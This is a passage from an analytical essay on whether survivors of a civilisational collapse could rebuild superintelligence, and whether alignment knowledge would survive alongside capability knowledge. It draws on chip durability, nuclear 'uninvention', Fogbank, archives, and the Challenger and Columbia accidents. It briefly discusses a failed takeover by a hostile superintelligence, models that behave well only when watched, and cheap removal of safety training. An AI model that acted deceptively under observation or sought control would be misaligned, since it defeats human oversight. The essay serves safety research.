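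Meta's experience suggests that chips would last longer. When it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the processors and their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. If every interruption meant the permanent loss of a chip, which exaggerates the damage, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year. At that rate, 39% of a stock of chips would remain after ten years, 6% after thirty and 1% after fifty. Losses would probably speed up as the chips aged, so the later figures are probably too high.

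These rates also assume that someone maintains the machines. Technicians must replace fans, pumps and power supplies, and keep out dust and damp. Without them, a data centre that lost its cooling would overheat and shut down within minutes or hours, leaving its chips idle. Idle chips avoid wear from heat and current, but moisture corrodes their connections, solder joints can crack, and some capacitors on the surrounding boards dry out. Many chips might stay usable for decades in a sealed store in a desert, but a flood could ruin them in a day.

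Repair crews could also strip parts from several broken servers to make one that works. This makes a large stock much more useful than a small one, even if most of it is damaged. But salvaging parts would not help with faults inside the processor, which nobody can repair without a chip factory.

### How much computing a second attempt would take

As of September 2025, the largest estimate that the research organisation Epoch AI had published for a single model's training compute was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Developers have probably used more since then, and Grok 4 was not superintelligent, so the figure is only a rough reference point. The calculations that follow are illustrative and do not come from Epoch AI.

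If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed, then 145,000 of them working for 100 days perform

145,000 × 100 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

With cooling and other equipment, each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so the chips together would need around 200 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. Few damaged societies could spare that much electricity.

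Better software could reduce the number of chips needed. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, or fallen nearly threefold a year. If it fell threefold a year for ten years, the same result would take about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times less compute. That would be about 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in eight months. The windmill that Rodriguez describes could power four H100s.

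The answer depends greatly on the rate of improvement and how long that improvement lasts. The table shows how many H100s a 100-day run would need.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 19,000 | 2,500 |
| 2 times | 4,500 | 140 |
| 3 times | 600 | 2 or 3 |

There are good reasons to distrust the bottom right-hand figure. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from, which earlier research had put at about 22,000-fold in total. They removed important innovations from small models to measure how much each had helped. Together, these accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from published research brought the total to less than 100-fold.

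Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with computing power, so it helps a small project much less than a huge one. A gain of 100 times over 11 years is only about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, survivors would still need 2,500 chips after a decade of progress. A small hydroelectric station could power them, but the survivors would have to find the chips, connect them and keep them working.

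Too little memory could also prevent a training run, even with enough computing power. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes for every weight, so one chip can train a model with roughly 5 billion weights. Many leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Developers can move some of the data to slower memory, but this slows training. They might eventually match today's models with much smaller ones, though nobody knows how small those could be.

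Software might not keep improving after a collapse either. The gains since 2012 came from an industry that had more researchers and more chips every year. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work besides the final training of its released models. Survivors with a few thousand chips could not run many experiments, so they would have to rely mainly on improvements made before the collapse.

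A long, prosperous period with the first superintelligence could have produced far more of these improvements than ten years of human research. If survivors kept the methods, the number of chips might hardly limit them. In the example, they would therefore need anywhere from a few chips to many thousands, and the higher figures are more plausible if they lack the best methods.

### What each route would leave

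A near miss would leave the hardware intact, and a failed takeover would probably leave enough of it to build another superintelligence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company had sold about four million chips of the H100's generation, and the 145,000 in the example are less than 4% of that total. People fighting a rogue AI might destroy the largest data centres and still leave many more than 145,000 chips intact. Even if chip production had stopped everywhere, a government could collect the surviving chips, repair the networks that connect them and supply the power, though this might take a few years.

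After a pandemic, an industrial region that survived with its engineers could probably restart some data centres within years. If nearly everyone died, the survivors would spend the first decade or two securing food, water and basic medicine while the chips decayed. Their grandchildren might restore the electricity supply and find very few processors that still worked. They would then need new chip factories, which would take decades at best, and probably centuries, to build.

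Nuclear war would be more likely to cause that delay from the start. Governments that saw superintelligence as a source of military power would have reason to target one another's data centres and chip factories. The most advanced factories are concentrated in Taiwan and South Korea, which could both be drawn into a war between nuclear powers. Some chips would survive in countries that escaped attack, but they might be too few or too scattered for a large training run unless the survivors had much better software. The slow decline that MacAskill imagines after a ban would have a similar result without any destruction, because the factories would close and, long afterwards, the last chips would wear out.

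If a hostile superintelligence stopped or left, the hardware people could use would depend on how long it had been in control. After a year or two, they might recover human-designed chips and still have engineers who remembered how to use them. After fifty years, most of those chips would have failed, and people might be unable to operate the machines that had replaced them. They might then have to start again from much older designs, even if the hardware around them was better than any that exists today.

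## Whether the knowledge of how to build AI could be lost

Working chips would be of little use to people who no longer knew how to train a model on them. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, thought that the invention of nuclear weapons could be undone. They disagreed with a group of American defence scholars who compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire and concluded that nobody could undo it. Much of MacKenzie and Spinardi's reasoning also applies to AI.

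### The "uninvention" of nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and so store, copy and send to strangers. Tacit knowledge includes skills that people have not fully written down, whether or not they could. Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they keep their balance, and they teach children by letting them try.

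A skill is lost when the last person who has it dies. Others may recreate it later, as archaeologists have done with flint toolmaking, but relearning it may take as long as learning it the first time, and nobody can be sure that the new skill is the same as the old one. If building nuclear weapons requires tacit knowledge, a gap of about two generations in that work could destroy the knowledge even if every document survived. MacKenzie and Spinardi say the weapons could be "uninvented" in the qualified sense that people could make them again only by reinventing them.

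Their evidence begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the study, describes how badly the physicists underestimated the work, although they understood most of the relevant physics by early 1943. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, had thought that about six theorists could solve the remaining theoretical problems, and the first plan provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, and many of them worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had expected to be simple. This is good evidence that turning a sound theory into a working device can take a great deal of further work. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, since Los Alamos could write down much of what it learned.

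MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that these were only approximations and that it took experience to know when to trust them. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. One interviewee thought the United States had only about fifty good designers. Another had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and had given up. Factory workers learned to fill gaps that even the most careful specifications left. As MacKenzie and Spinardi point out, some interviewees were fighting a ban on nuclear testing and their jobs were under threat, so they had reason to exaggerate how much depended on their judgement.

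The early history of nuclear weapons suggests that written instructions are not enough to copy a bomb quickly, even with the materials. In 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb. Stalin made copying it a top priority, but this took four years, slightly longer than building the original. When Yuli Khariton, the scientist in charge, asked for 70 people, an official wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that they had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, with help from scientists who had worked on it, but took five years and produced something noticeably different. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's files when it opened in 1952, but none of its tests succeeded until 1955.

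These delays have other possible causes. The Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, and Livermore had deliberately tried something new. In addition, every foreign programme that MacKenzie and Spinardi studied seems to have succeeded at its first test. They accept that this counts against the idea that such skills can spread only through personal contact.

They admit other limits. Later builders know that the task is possible and roughly how hard it is. They can borrow skills from related work, such as civil nuclear power. There may also be easier ways to make something crude, and in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they warned that people willing to take short cuts might manage this fairly quickly. All these limits apply to AI. Survivors would know that their predecessors had built a superintelligence. Many people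 with no experience of AI can program, and a crude system could still be dangerous.

A collapse would be worse than the nuclear case in one respect, though, because the survivors might have lost the documents as well as the skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi assume that explicit knowledge is safe if enough copies exist, "barring social catastrophe", and a collapse would be such a catastrophe.

Later writers have taken up the argument in discussing whether countries could reverse nuclear disarmament. Christopher Ford, excerpted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, allows that Jonathan Schell may be right that nobody can erase the knowledge from the world. But he thinks a country that had given up its weapons could find it terribly hard to relearn how to make them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the fading of tacit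 knowledge as one part of a larger process, in which the materials, institutions and shared beliefs that support a weapons programme also break down. Building AI depends on a similar combination, so written knowledge of how to do it could survive long after everyone had lost the ability to use it.

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, which put some of these ideas to a partial test. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the weapons laboratories, described senior scientists training successors to look after devices they could not test, partly with data left in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s. *Repairing Credibility* (2012), by Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke, describes this period as a kind of repair, in which weapons scientists had to find new grounds for trusting both the weapons and their own judgement. They came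 to rely more on simulation and on experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. This suggests that a well-funded institution can replace some of the knowledge it loses with knowledge of a different kind, but survivors of a collapse might have no such institution.

### A material the United States could no longer make

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American warheads. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, began a programme to refurbish one type of warhead and needed to make Fogbank again. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the NNSA no longer knew how. It had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left. It had also dismantled the factory, except for a small pilot plant.

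The NNSA recognised the danger early and planned to spend two years practising in a new factory. The factory opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the final batches of Fogbank turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve the problem in time, so the agency finished its first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The episode cost $69 million, of which about $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on developing a substitute, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited for work.

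The original workers had never had some of the missing knowledge. According to an article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern purification removed. Nobody had realised at the time that the impurity mattered, so retired workers could have described every step they remembered without mentioning it.

The NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In a statement in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said it had faced the normal difficulties of starting a complex process from scratch, which the loss of experienced staff had made worse. It also said the new material was at least as good as the old. The campaign group NukeWatch, in *Curating the Stockpile*, noted that officials had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for entirely new warheads, when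 they only had to make its production a priority.

GAO blamed poor management as well as forgetting. The NNSA had stopped paying for work at the pilot plant when other programmes seemed more important, and the delay in opening the new factory was almost exactly as long as the delay to the warheads. The $69 million was only 1–3% of the NNSA's various estimates for the whole programme. The case shows that even a rich organisation that still has its files and some of its equipment can lose know-how within about two decades, but can also recover it at a modest cost. The NNSA had national laboratories to investigate what had gone wrong and old warheads that still contained the original material. People trying to repair an AI training process after a collapse might have neither expert help nor a working example.

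### What AI developers know how to do

Large training runs also depend on judgement. About 20 times while Google was training its PaLM language model, announced in 2022, the model's errors suddenly jumped. Each time, engineers went back to a version saved shortly before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. This worked, although they could not fully explain the jumps, since the same data caused no trouble at other points in training. Meta published a logbook from the training of another model, OPT-175B, which shows that engineers had to restart the training by hand at least 35 times in two months. Such records preserve some tacit knowledge in writing, but leading companies now keep many of their methods secret.

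The number of people with a skill matters as well. The MIRI researchers whose plan for a ban appeared earlier thought that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to research towards superintelligence. If 20,000 could, and a disaster killed 99% of humanity at random, about 200 would survive. But a large project needs many different specialists. Suppose it needs ten specialisms and 100 people have each one. The chance that at least one person survives in every specialism is

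(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

With 500 people in each specialism, the chance rises to about 94%. If the disaster killed 90% of humanity rather than 99%, the chance would be close to 100% even with 100 people in each. Skills that a few dozen people share are therefore much more likely to be lost than skills that a few thousand share, particularly in the worst disasters. The survivors would also have to find one another and train successors within their working lives, while most people were busy growing food.

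Unlike nuclear weapons, AI could help survivors rebuild the technology. MacKenzie and Spinardi described tacit knowledge as a major obstacle to putting human knowledge into machines. Today's language models have partly overcome that obstacle by learning from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. Much of what they can do resembles tacit knowledge, but people can copy it as a file. Survivors with one working computer and a modest model could ask it how to repair a generator or why a training run had failed. It would sometimes be wrong, but unlike a single surviving engineer, it could teach many people at once.

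If people had relied on a superintelligence for so long that they no longer understood its methods, there would be no retired experts to consult, and they might have to start from what their ancestors knew before the first superintelligence. The AI might have written excellent textbooks for them, but few people would have had any reason to practise what was in them.

### How long the files would last

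Nearly everything written about modern AI is digital. Solid-state drives store information as electric charge, which slowly leaks away when the drive has no power. The industry standard requires a worn consumer drive to keep its data for one year without power at 30°C, although a new drive in a cool room would probably last much longer. Other media last longer but may need special equipment to read.

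| Medium | Likely life without power | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | One to several years | A compatible computer |
| Hard disk | Perhaps a decade or two | A compatible computer, sometimes expert repair |
| Magnetic tape | Up to about 30 years | The right model of tape drive |
| Archival film | 500–1,000 years by design | A lens for printed pages, a scanner and computer for data |
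| Acid-free paper or microfilm | Centuries in good conditions | Eyes, or a lens |

A large number of copies would help, but less than one might expect. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model survive a collapse, and a tenth of the remaining copies become unreadable each year. After fifty years, about 50 would be left. The number of copies, N, would fall to one after

t = ln N / −ln(1 − 0.1)

years, or about 87 years. Starting with a million copies would postpone that point only to year 131. If somebody made fresh copies every decade, however, a single collection could last as long as people could still make disks.

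Someone who found a readable disk would still need software to run the model on it. A model usually runs on a library such as PyTorch, which depends on compatible versions of drivers, an operating system and compilers. Some commercial programs also won't start without contacting a licence server. But people can avoid most of this if they accept slower results. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has written a program that runs a small version of Meta's Llama 2 model in about 700 lines of the programming language C, and another that trains a small language model in about 1,000 lines. At 50 lines to a page, the two would fill about 34 pages.

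The core ideas of modern AI might fit in a small book. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer is 15 pages long. A reader with a good scientific education could learn from such a book what to build and why it works, and would avoid decades of research on less successful approaches. The book could not hold all the smaller improvements made since, so its readers would need far more chips than today's developers to get the same result.

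It could not hold the training data either. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A library of ten million books averaging 100,000 words would contain roughly 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth as many, and someone would have to scan every book. Unless survivors found a way to train models on less text, the loss of the internet could hold them back even if they had a perfect description of the method.

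The GitHub Arctic Code Vault is probably the best-known attempt to preserve software through a collapse. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, copied its active public projects on 2 February 2020 and stored them on 186 reels of film in a former coal mine on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen. The collection holds 21 terabytes, mostly as patterns of dots that a computer must decode, with instructions that people can read directly. It includes the code of PyTorch and other libraries for building AI, but GitHub left large binary files out of most projects, so the vault is not a store of trained models. The copy was made a few months before GPT-3 appeared and before most of the research on making large language models safe, so someone who recovered the vault would learn much more about building a language model than about controlling one.

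Film could hold weights too. The vault's reels average about 113 gigabytes, so a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would fit on nine reels. Companies that publish the weights of their models have already spread copies across the world. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Secrecy therefore protects a lead only briefly in a working industry, because rivals can hire experienced staff, buy chips and study the leader's product. The four-month lag is a poor guide to how long people without those advantages would take. Most developers of open models also keep their training data and much of their method secret, so survivors might be able to run such a model for years without being able to make a better one.

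### Whether safety knowledge would survive as well

People need capability knowledge to make AI powerful and safety knowledge to make it do what they intend. The balance between the two after a collapse may matter more than the total amount that survives. Survivors who kept only capability knowledge could build a powerful system before they knew how to control it, while those who lost both would have a long time to learn about AI before they could build anything dangerous.

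A simple model makes the comparison clearer. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a recovered society would need C years to rediscover how to build a superintelligence and S years to learn how to align one. It inherits a fraction c of the capability knowledge and s of the safety knowledge, which shortens the two tasks to (1 − c)C and (1 − s)S years. Useful safety work cannot begin until there are primitive systems to study, which happens after a fraction f of the capability work. Alignment is ready in time if

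(1 − s)S ≤ (1 − f)(1 − c)C.

The table uses C = 40, S = 15 and f = 0.5, except in the last two rows, where f is zero because survivors have working models to study from the start.

| What survives | Years available for safety work | Years needed | Alignment is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of knowledge | 20 | 15 | 5 years early |
| 80% of capability knowledge only | 4 | 15 | 11 years late |
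| 80% of both | 4 | 3 | 1 year early |
| 80% of capability knowledge, plus old models to study | 8 | 15 | 7 years late |
| The same, if the old models halve the safety work | 8 | 7.5 | Half a year early |

Inheriting only capability knowledge is the worst outcome in the table. Losing everything is safer, but it would leave people poor and ignorant for much longer. The last two rows show the case for inheriting working models. Researchers cannot learn much about how an AI behaves without one to study, and people who inherited working models could start studying them decades before their own industry produced any. They could also use the models as assistants. Whether this would make up for the time they lost depends on how much the old models could help and whether anyone used the head start for safety.

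The model assumes that people build a superintelligence as soon as they can. If they waited another 11 years, even the case in the second row would be safe. The inheritance is therefore most dangerous where rival groups have it and each fears that another will build one first.

Knowledge of how to build AI would probably survive better than knowledge of how to make it safe. More people have it, and published weights preserve a model's abilities even if nobody understands them. The weights also preserve the effects of safety training, but those are easier to remove. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from Llama 2 models with a single graphics processor and less than $200. Survivors could do the same on purpose, or by accident while retraining a model for another task.

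Much safety knowledge is also about failure. Experienced researchers know which methods looked promising and then stopped working, and which kinds of odd behaviour turned out to matter. People publish failures less often than successes. Survivors who had only the successful methods might repeat old mistakes.

Mistakes in capability knowledge are also easier to correct than mistakes in safety knowledge. Builders who are missing a page of training instructions will get a poor model and try again, much as Khariton's team repeated the American experiments. If the missing page is about safety, the model may work well and seem obedient until it is powerful enough to do serious harm. Safety researchers would be in a similar position to Gusterson's young weapons scientists, who had to judge devices they could not test under real conditions, although the weapons scientists could at least consult colleagues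 who had seen real tests.

### Whether survivors would rediscover how to align AI

The main reason to worry less about this imbalance is Peter Salib's argument that anyone able to build a superintelligence would probably find much of what they needed to align it. Recent history gives this argument some support. In 2022, OpenAI trained language models on people's judgements of which answers were better, a method researchers had developed partly for alignment. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Anyone building AI again would have a strong commercial reason to discover a similar method, because a model that doesn't follow instructions is hard to sell.

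In the model above, rediscovery makes S and C depend on each other, since some capability work would also count as safety work. If capability work covered two thirds of the safety work, the 15 years would shrink to five. Survivors who had kept 80% of capability knowledge and no safety knowledge would be one year late instead of 11.

It is very uncertain how much safety knowledge companies would rediscover just by trying to make useful products. Customers notice when a model gives rude or useless answers, so companies have a strong reason to fix that. Customers would not notice if a model behaved well only because it expected to be watched. Research into hidden aims may not make a product more useful, and builders in a hurry could reach superintelligence without it. The Fogbank workers got the right result for years without understanding why, and found out only after production failed. People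 who rediscovered how to make an AI obedient might not understand why their method worked either, and if it failed on a superintelligence, they might not get a chance to investigate.

### Writing safety knowledge on durable media

People concerned about Sisyphus risk have proposed recording the main lessons of alignment on acid-free paper, microfilm or etched metal and storing copies in many places. Newer methods can store much more data in quartz glass or DNA, but reading it would take equipment that a damaged society would lack. Etched metal is better suited to a collapse. The Long Now Foundation's Rosetta Disk, a nickel disc about three inches wide, holds more than 13,000 pages about the world's languages and can be read with a good microscope.

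Keeping the knowledge on paper would be cheap enough. Printing a 20-volume set for 10,000 libraries would take 200,000 books, which at $50 each would cost $10 million, less than half of what the NNSA spent on fixing Fogbank production. Wide distribution would protect the books from any single war or fire. They would also need to include a good deal of basic mathematics and computing, and to allow for changes in language, since few people today can read the English of a thousand years ago without special study.

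Deciding what to write is harder. The weapons designer who gave up on his textbook had colleagues to read it and a laboratory where they could practise, and his subject was several decades old. Alignment researchers would have to write for strangers about a field that changes every year. They could still improve on a collection of published papers by recording failed methods, explaining why successful ones work and including exercises that readers could try on small models to gain some experience of their own. They could also write down conditions that seem too ordinary to mention, although the Fogbank impurity suggests that they would miss some.

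An archive of safety knowledge would also help people build AI, because explaining how to control a training process requires explaining how training works. In the third row of the table, survivors have 80% of both kinds of knowledge and finish the safety work a year early. If the archive that gave them the safety knowledge also raised their share of capability knowledge to 90%, they would have only two years for safety work that takes three. This risk is a good reason to leave out details that serve only to make models more powerful, but a weaker reason to write nothing, since capability knowledge may well survive anyway. Editors could reduce the danger by placing safety manuals wherever people already store AI code and weights, so that anyone who recovered the code and weights would also find the manuals.

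Practice preserves skills better than written records do. Carpenters at the Ise shrine in Japan have rebuilt its main buildings about every twenty years since the seventh century, so each generation can learn from the one before. Civil wars stopped the rebuilding for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. When it resumed, the builders could draw on the skills of carpenters elsewhere in Japan, who had kept building in wood. No comparable trade outside the AI industry would preserve the skills of alignment research. A well-supplied refuge could keep a few researchers and some computers, and the researchers could train apprentices on small models. But the refuge would have to feed people for generations while they practised a skill with no immediate use, and their neighbours might object.

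### Keeping an aligned system running

Survivors might do better to keep an aligned AI running. It could hold both kinds of knowledge, answer questions that no author had foreseen and supervise people as they learned. If it were a superintelligence, they might never need to build another, because they would still have one.

Running a model takes far less equipment than training one. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, as much as 13 H100s have. Sixteen would leave enough working space and use about 22 kilowatts, which four of the electric windmills that Rodriguez describes could supply. With a few hundred spare chips in dry storage, technicians might keep the system running for several decades, and people could use it in that time to learn how to make replacements. But a superintelligence might need thousands of times as many chips, and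 nobody knows whether a smaller version would keep its abilities or its aims.

The system's keepers would also need to know that it was still aligned. Before the collapse, a whole staff might have monitored it, corrected its errors and protected it from tampering, but a few survivors might have to trust it without being able to check its alignment. They could restore damaged weights from extra copies, but a skilled person with access to the machines could retrain the system for his own purposes, as Lermen and his colleagues did with Llama 2.

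Other survivors might try to seize or destroy a single copy, just as governments might fight to prevent a rival's monopoly on superintelligence. Several copies in different regions would be safer against fire, theft and equipment failure, and would give no group a monopoly. But each extra copy would need loyal keepers, and one group that altered its copy could put all the others in danger.

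## How long the memory of a disaster changes what societies do

Keepers who guard an aligned AI, or inspectors who enforce a ban, have to take the danger seriously long after everyone who saw the first disaster has died. Remembering the disaster is not enough, because people can know about a danger and still choose to live near it. Schoolchildren around the world learn how Vesuvius buried Pompeii in AD 79, yet around 700,000 people live in the area that Italy plans to evacuate before the next large eruption.

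A warning can reach later generations through living witnesses, institutions or texts. Witnesses remember how frightened they were and can pass on some of that fear. An institution, such as a law or a safety office, can make people careful even if they have forgotten why it exists. A text can outlast both, but it helps only if someone reads it and acts on it.

Stories passed on by word of mouth last about three generations. A Strasbourg chronicler wrote that nobody alive during the Rhine flood of 1343 had imagined or heard of one so large. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* takes this to mean that the river had not risen so high for at least a century. But a disaster may no longer affect what people do long before they stop talking about it.

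### Villages founded after great floods

Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, measured how long floods affected where people founded new villages and towns. They chose seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. They used written records and archaeological finds to date 1,293 settlements in what is now the Czech Republic, and measured each one's height above the nearest river or stream. For each flood, they compared settlements founded in the 25 years before it with those founded in each of the next two 25-year periods.

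In the first 25 years after a flood, founders of settlements chose higher ground than before. In the next 25, they went back to about the old height, and there was no further trend over the following two generations. A model in which the height rose and then fell fitted the data better than one in which it changed steadily. Chance alone would produce so large a difference in fit only about 1.5% of the time. Fanta and colleagues conclude that people stay cautious while eyewitnesses can remind them, and that this caution fades within two generations.

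The seven floods came 121 years apart on average, and the shortest gap was 61 years. On these results, founders had always become careless again decades before the next extreme flood. In earlier calculations about a ban on superintelligence, every generation was equally likely to keep it. If people respond to AI disasters as they did to floods, the generation that saw the disaster would be much more likely to keep the ban than its grandchildren.

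There are two reasons for caution about this result. The researchers compared the Vltava's basin with the rest of the country, but settlements outside the basin moved uphill even more. They suggest that many of the floods struck most of Central Europe. That is plausible, but it means they had no unflooded area for comparison, so something else could have pushed new villages uphill at the same times. The figure of 25 years also comes partly from counting in 25-year blocks, which made it impossible to tell whether founders became careless after 15 years or after 35.

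They also looked at 252 settlements in valleys with mapped flood zones. Overall, the share inside the zones did not differ significantly between settlements founded in the years before a flood and those founded in the years after. Over the centuries, the share grew among those founded before floods, probably because a rising population had already taken the safer land, but it did not grow among those founded after. This fits the idea that a recent flood discouraged people from settling in the zones, but it is weaker evidence than the change in height.

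Founders may instead have remembered the floods and decided that the river was worth the risk, because they needed water every day and an extreme flood came only once in several generations. Fanta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. This matters for AI because better records would help people who had forgotten a danger but do little for those who knew about it and accepted it. A superintelligence would offer its owners far more than a convenient water supply, so survivors' descendants might accept the risk even sooner.

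Chroniclers wrote accounts of the great floods, but Fanta and his colleagues see no sign that these affected where ordinary people built. The villages' founders also had no map of how far the water had reached, so even if they knew to build higher, they might not have known how much higher.

A text can do better if it gives a clear instruction in the right place. In Aneyoshi, a hamlet on Japan's north-east coast, a tsunami killed nearly everyone in 1896. People rebuilt near the water, and another tsunami killed nearly everyone in 1933. The survivors then put up a stone telling people not to build below it. Residents obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of their houses. Many other towns on that coast had similar stones but had built below them. Only 78 years separated the 1933 and 2011 tsunamis, so some Aneyoshi residents in 2011 could have known people who survived the earlier one.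 An AI archive would have to persuade readers who had never met a survivor, and its instruction would be much harder to follow than a rule against building below a stone.

### What NASA kept and lost after Challenger

Rules and offices should be able to preserve a lesson longer than witnesses can, because new staff have to follow them. NASA, the American space agency, had an unusually good opportunity to create such rules and offices after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one booster rocket. The rubber seals in these joints, called O-rings, had eroded on earlier flights, and engineers had warned the night before the launch that cold weather could make them fail.

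NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the joint. On the advice of a presidential commission, it moved control of the shuttle programme to its headquarters and created a new safety office. The recovery cost about $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. The commission had wanted the new office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA let each space flight centre keep its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

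On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. The two accidents had different physical causes, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) that many of the organisational causes were the same. Once again, managers worried too little about equipment that did not behave as designed, safety staff failed to intervene, and the launch schedule put everyone under pressure.

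The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote most of the chapter comparing the accidents, calls part of this process the "normalization of deviance" in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The shuttle's designers had not expected O-rings to erode or foam to hit the vehicle. When each first happened, engineers investigated and decided the shuttle could tolerate the damage. That decision became a precedent, so they took later cases as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as expected. When a worse case also ended safely, they widened the range of damage they considered normal. Each step was only slightly riskier than the one before, so nobody had to decide to accept a serious danger.

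In October 2002, a large piece of foam struck one of a space shuttle's boosters. Managers gave the incident a lower priority than similar earlier ones and eventually postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight. When foam hit Columbia, engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers cancelled one request because it had not gone through proper channels and asked the engineers to show that the pictures were necessary. As in 1986, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

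Between the two accidents, the shuttle completed 87 missions, which people inside NASA took as a sign that the problems were under control. In September 2001, a senior official testified that the agency had reduced the shuttle's risk more than fivefold. But a long run of successes is weak evidence about a rare disaster. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 50 on every flight, NASA would still have had about a 17% chance of completing all 87 safely. At 1 in 100, the chance would have been about 42%.

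The shuttle programme's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the Columbia accident, and NASA cut its safety staff because it believed contractors would take over their work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) also found that the reforms after Challenger had made people overconfident, because NASA had changed so much that many of its staff assumed the system was now safe.

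NASA officials objected to the comparison with Challenger, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*. They said that since that accident, even junior employees could stop a launch by raising concerns beforehand. This was an improvement, but it gave little protection against a danger that nearly everyone had come to see as routine. The historian Alex Roland told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that NASA had responded to Challenger in just the right way, but that its resolve had then eroded.

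The Challenger and Columbia accidents were 17 years apart, so many people who had witnessed the first were still alive at the time of the second. The astronaut Sally Ride served on both investigations. NASA went back to its old habits sooner than the founders of Czech villages seem to have done, even though it had written rules, an expert staff and a full account of what had gone wrong. People could hold the safety reviews that its rules required without worrying about the risks.

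The investigators expected the same thing to happen again. In *A Look Ahead* (2003), the last part of their report, they wrote that staff would be very careful for a while after Columbia, but that this effort would "inevitably dissipate over time". Warwick reported in *Flight International* that they did not trust renewed vigilance to keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. They therefore wanted an independent engineering authority to set technical requirements without being responsible for schedules or costs. NASA flew 22 more missions without another loss and retired the shuttle in 2011, too soon to show whether the new arrangements would last.

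Commercial aviation has stayed safe for much longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The agency investigates crashes in great detail and keeps fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. Airlines fly so often that investigators always have new failures and near misses to study, so nobody has to rely on the memory of a single disaster decades earlier. An institution guarding against a second superintelligence would lack this steady supply of reminders, and the better it did its job, the fewer it would have to show new staff why the job mattered.

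### Pandemics and dangerous virus research

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, but MacAskill has pointed out that it did not prepare the world for Covid-19. This suggests that even a terrible disaster may not make later generations careful. One reply is that past pandemics helped by contributing to the research that produced Covid-19 vaccines quickly.

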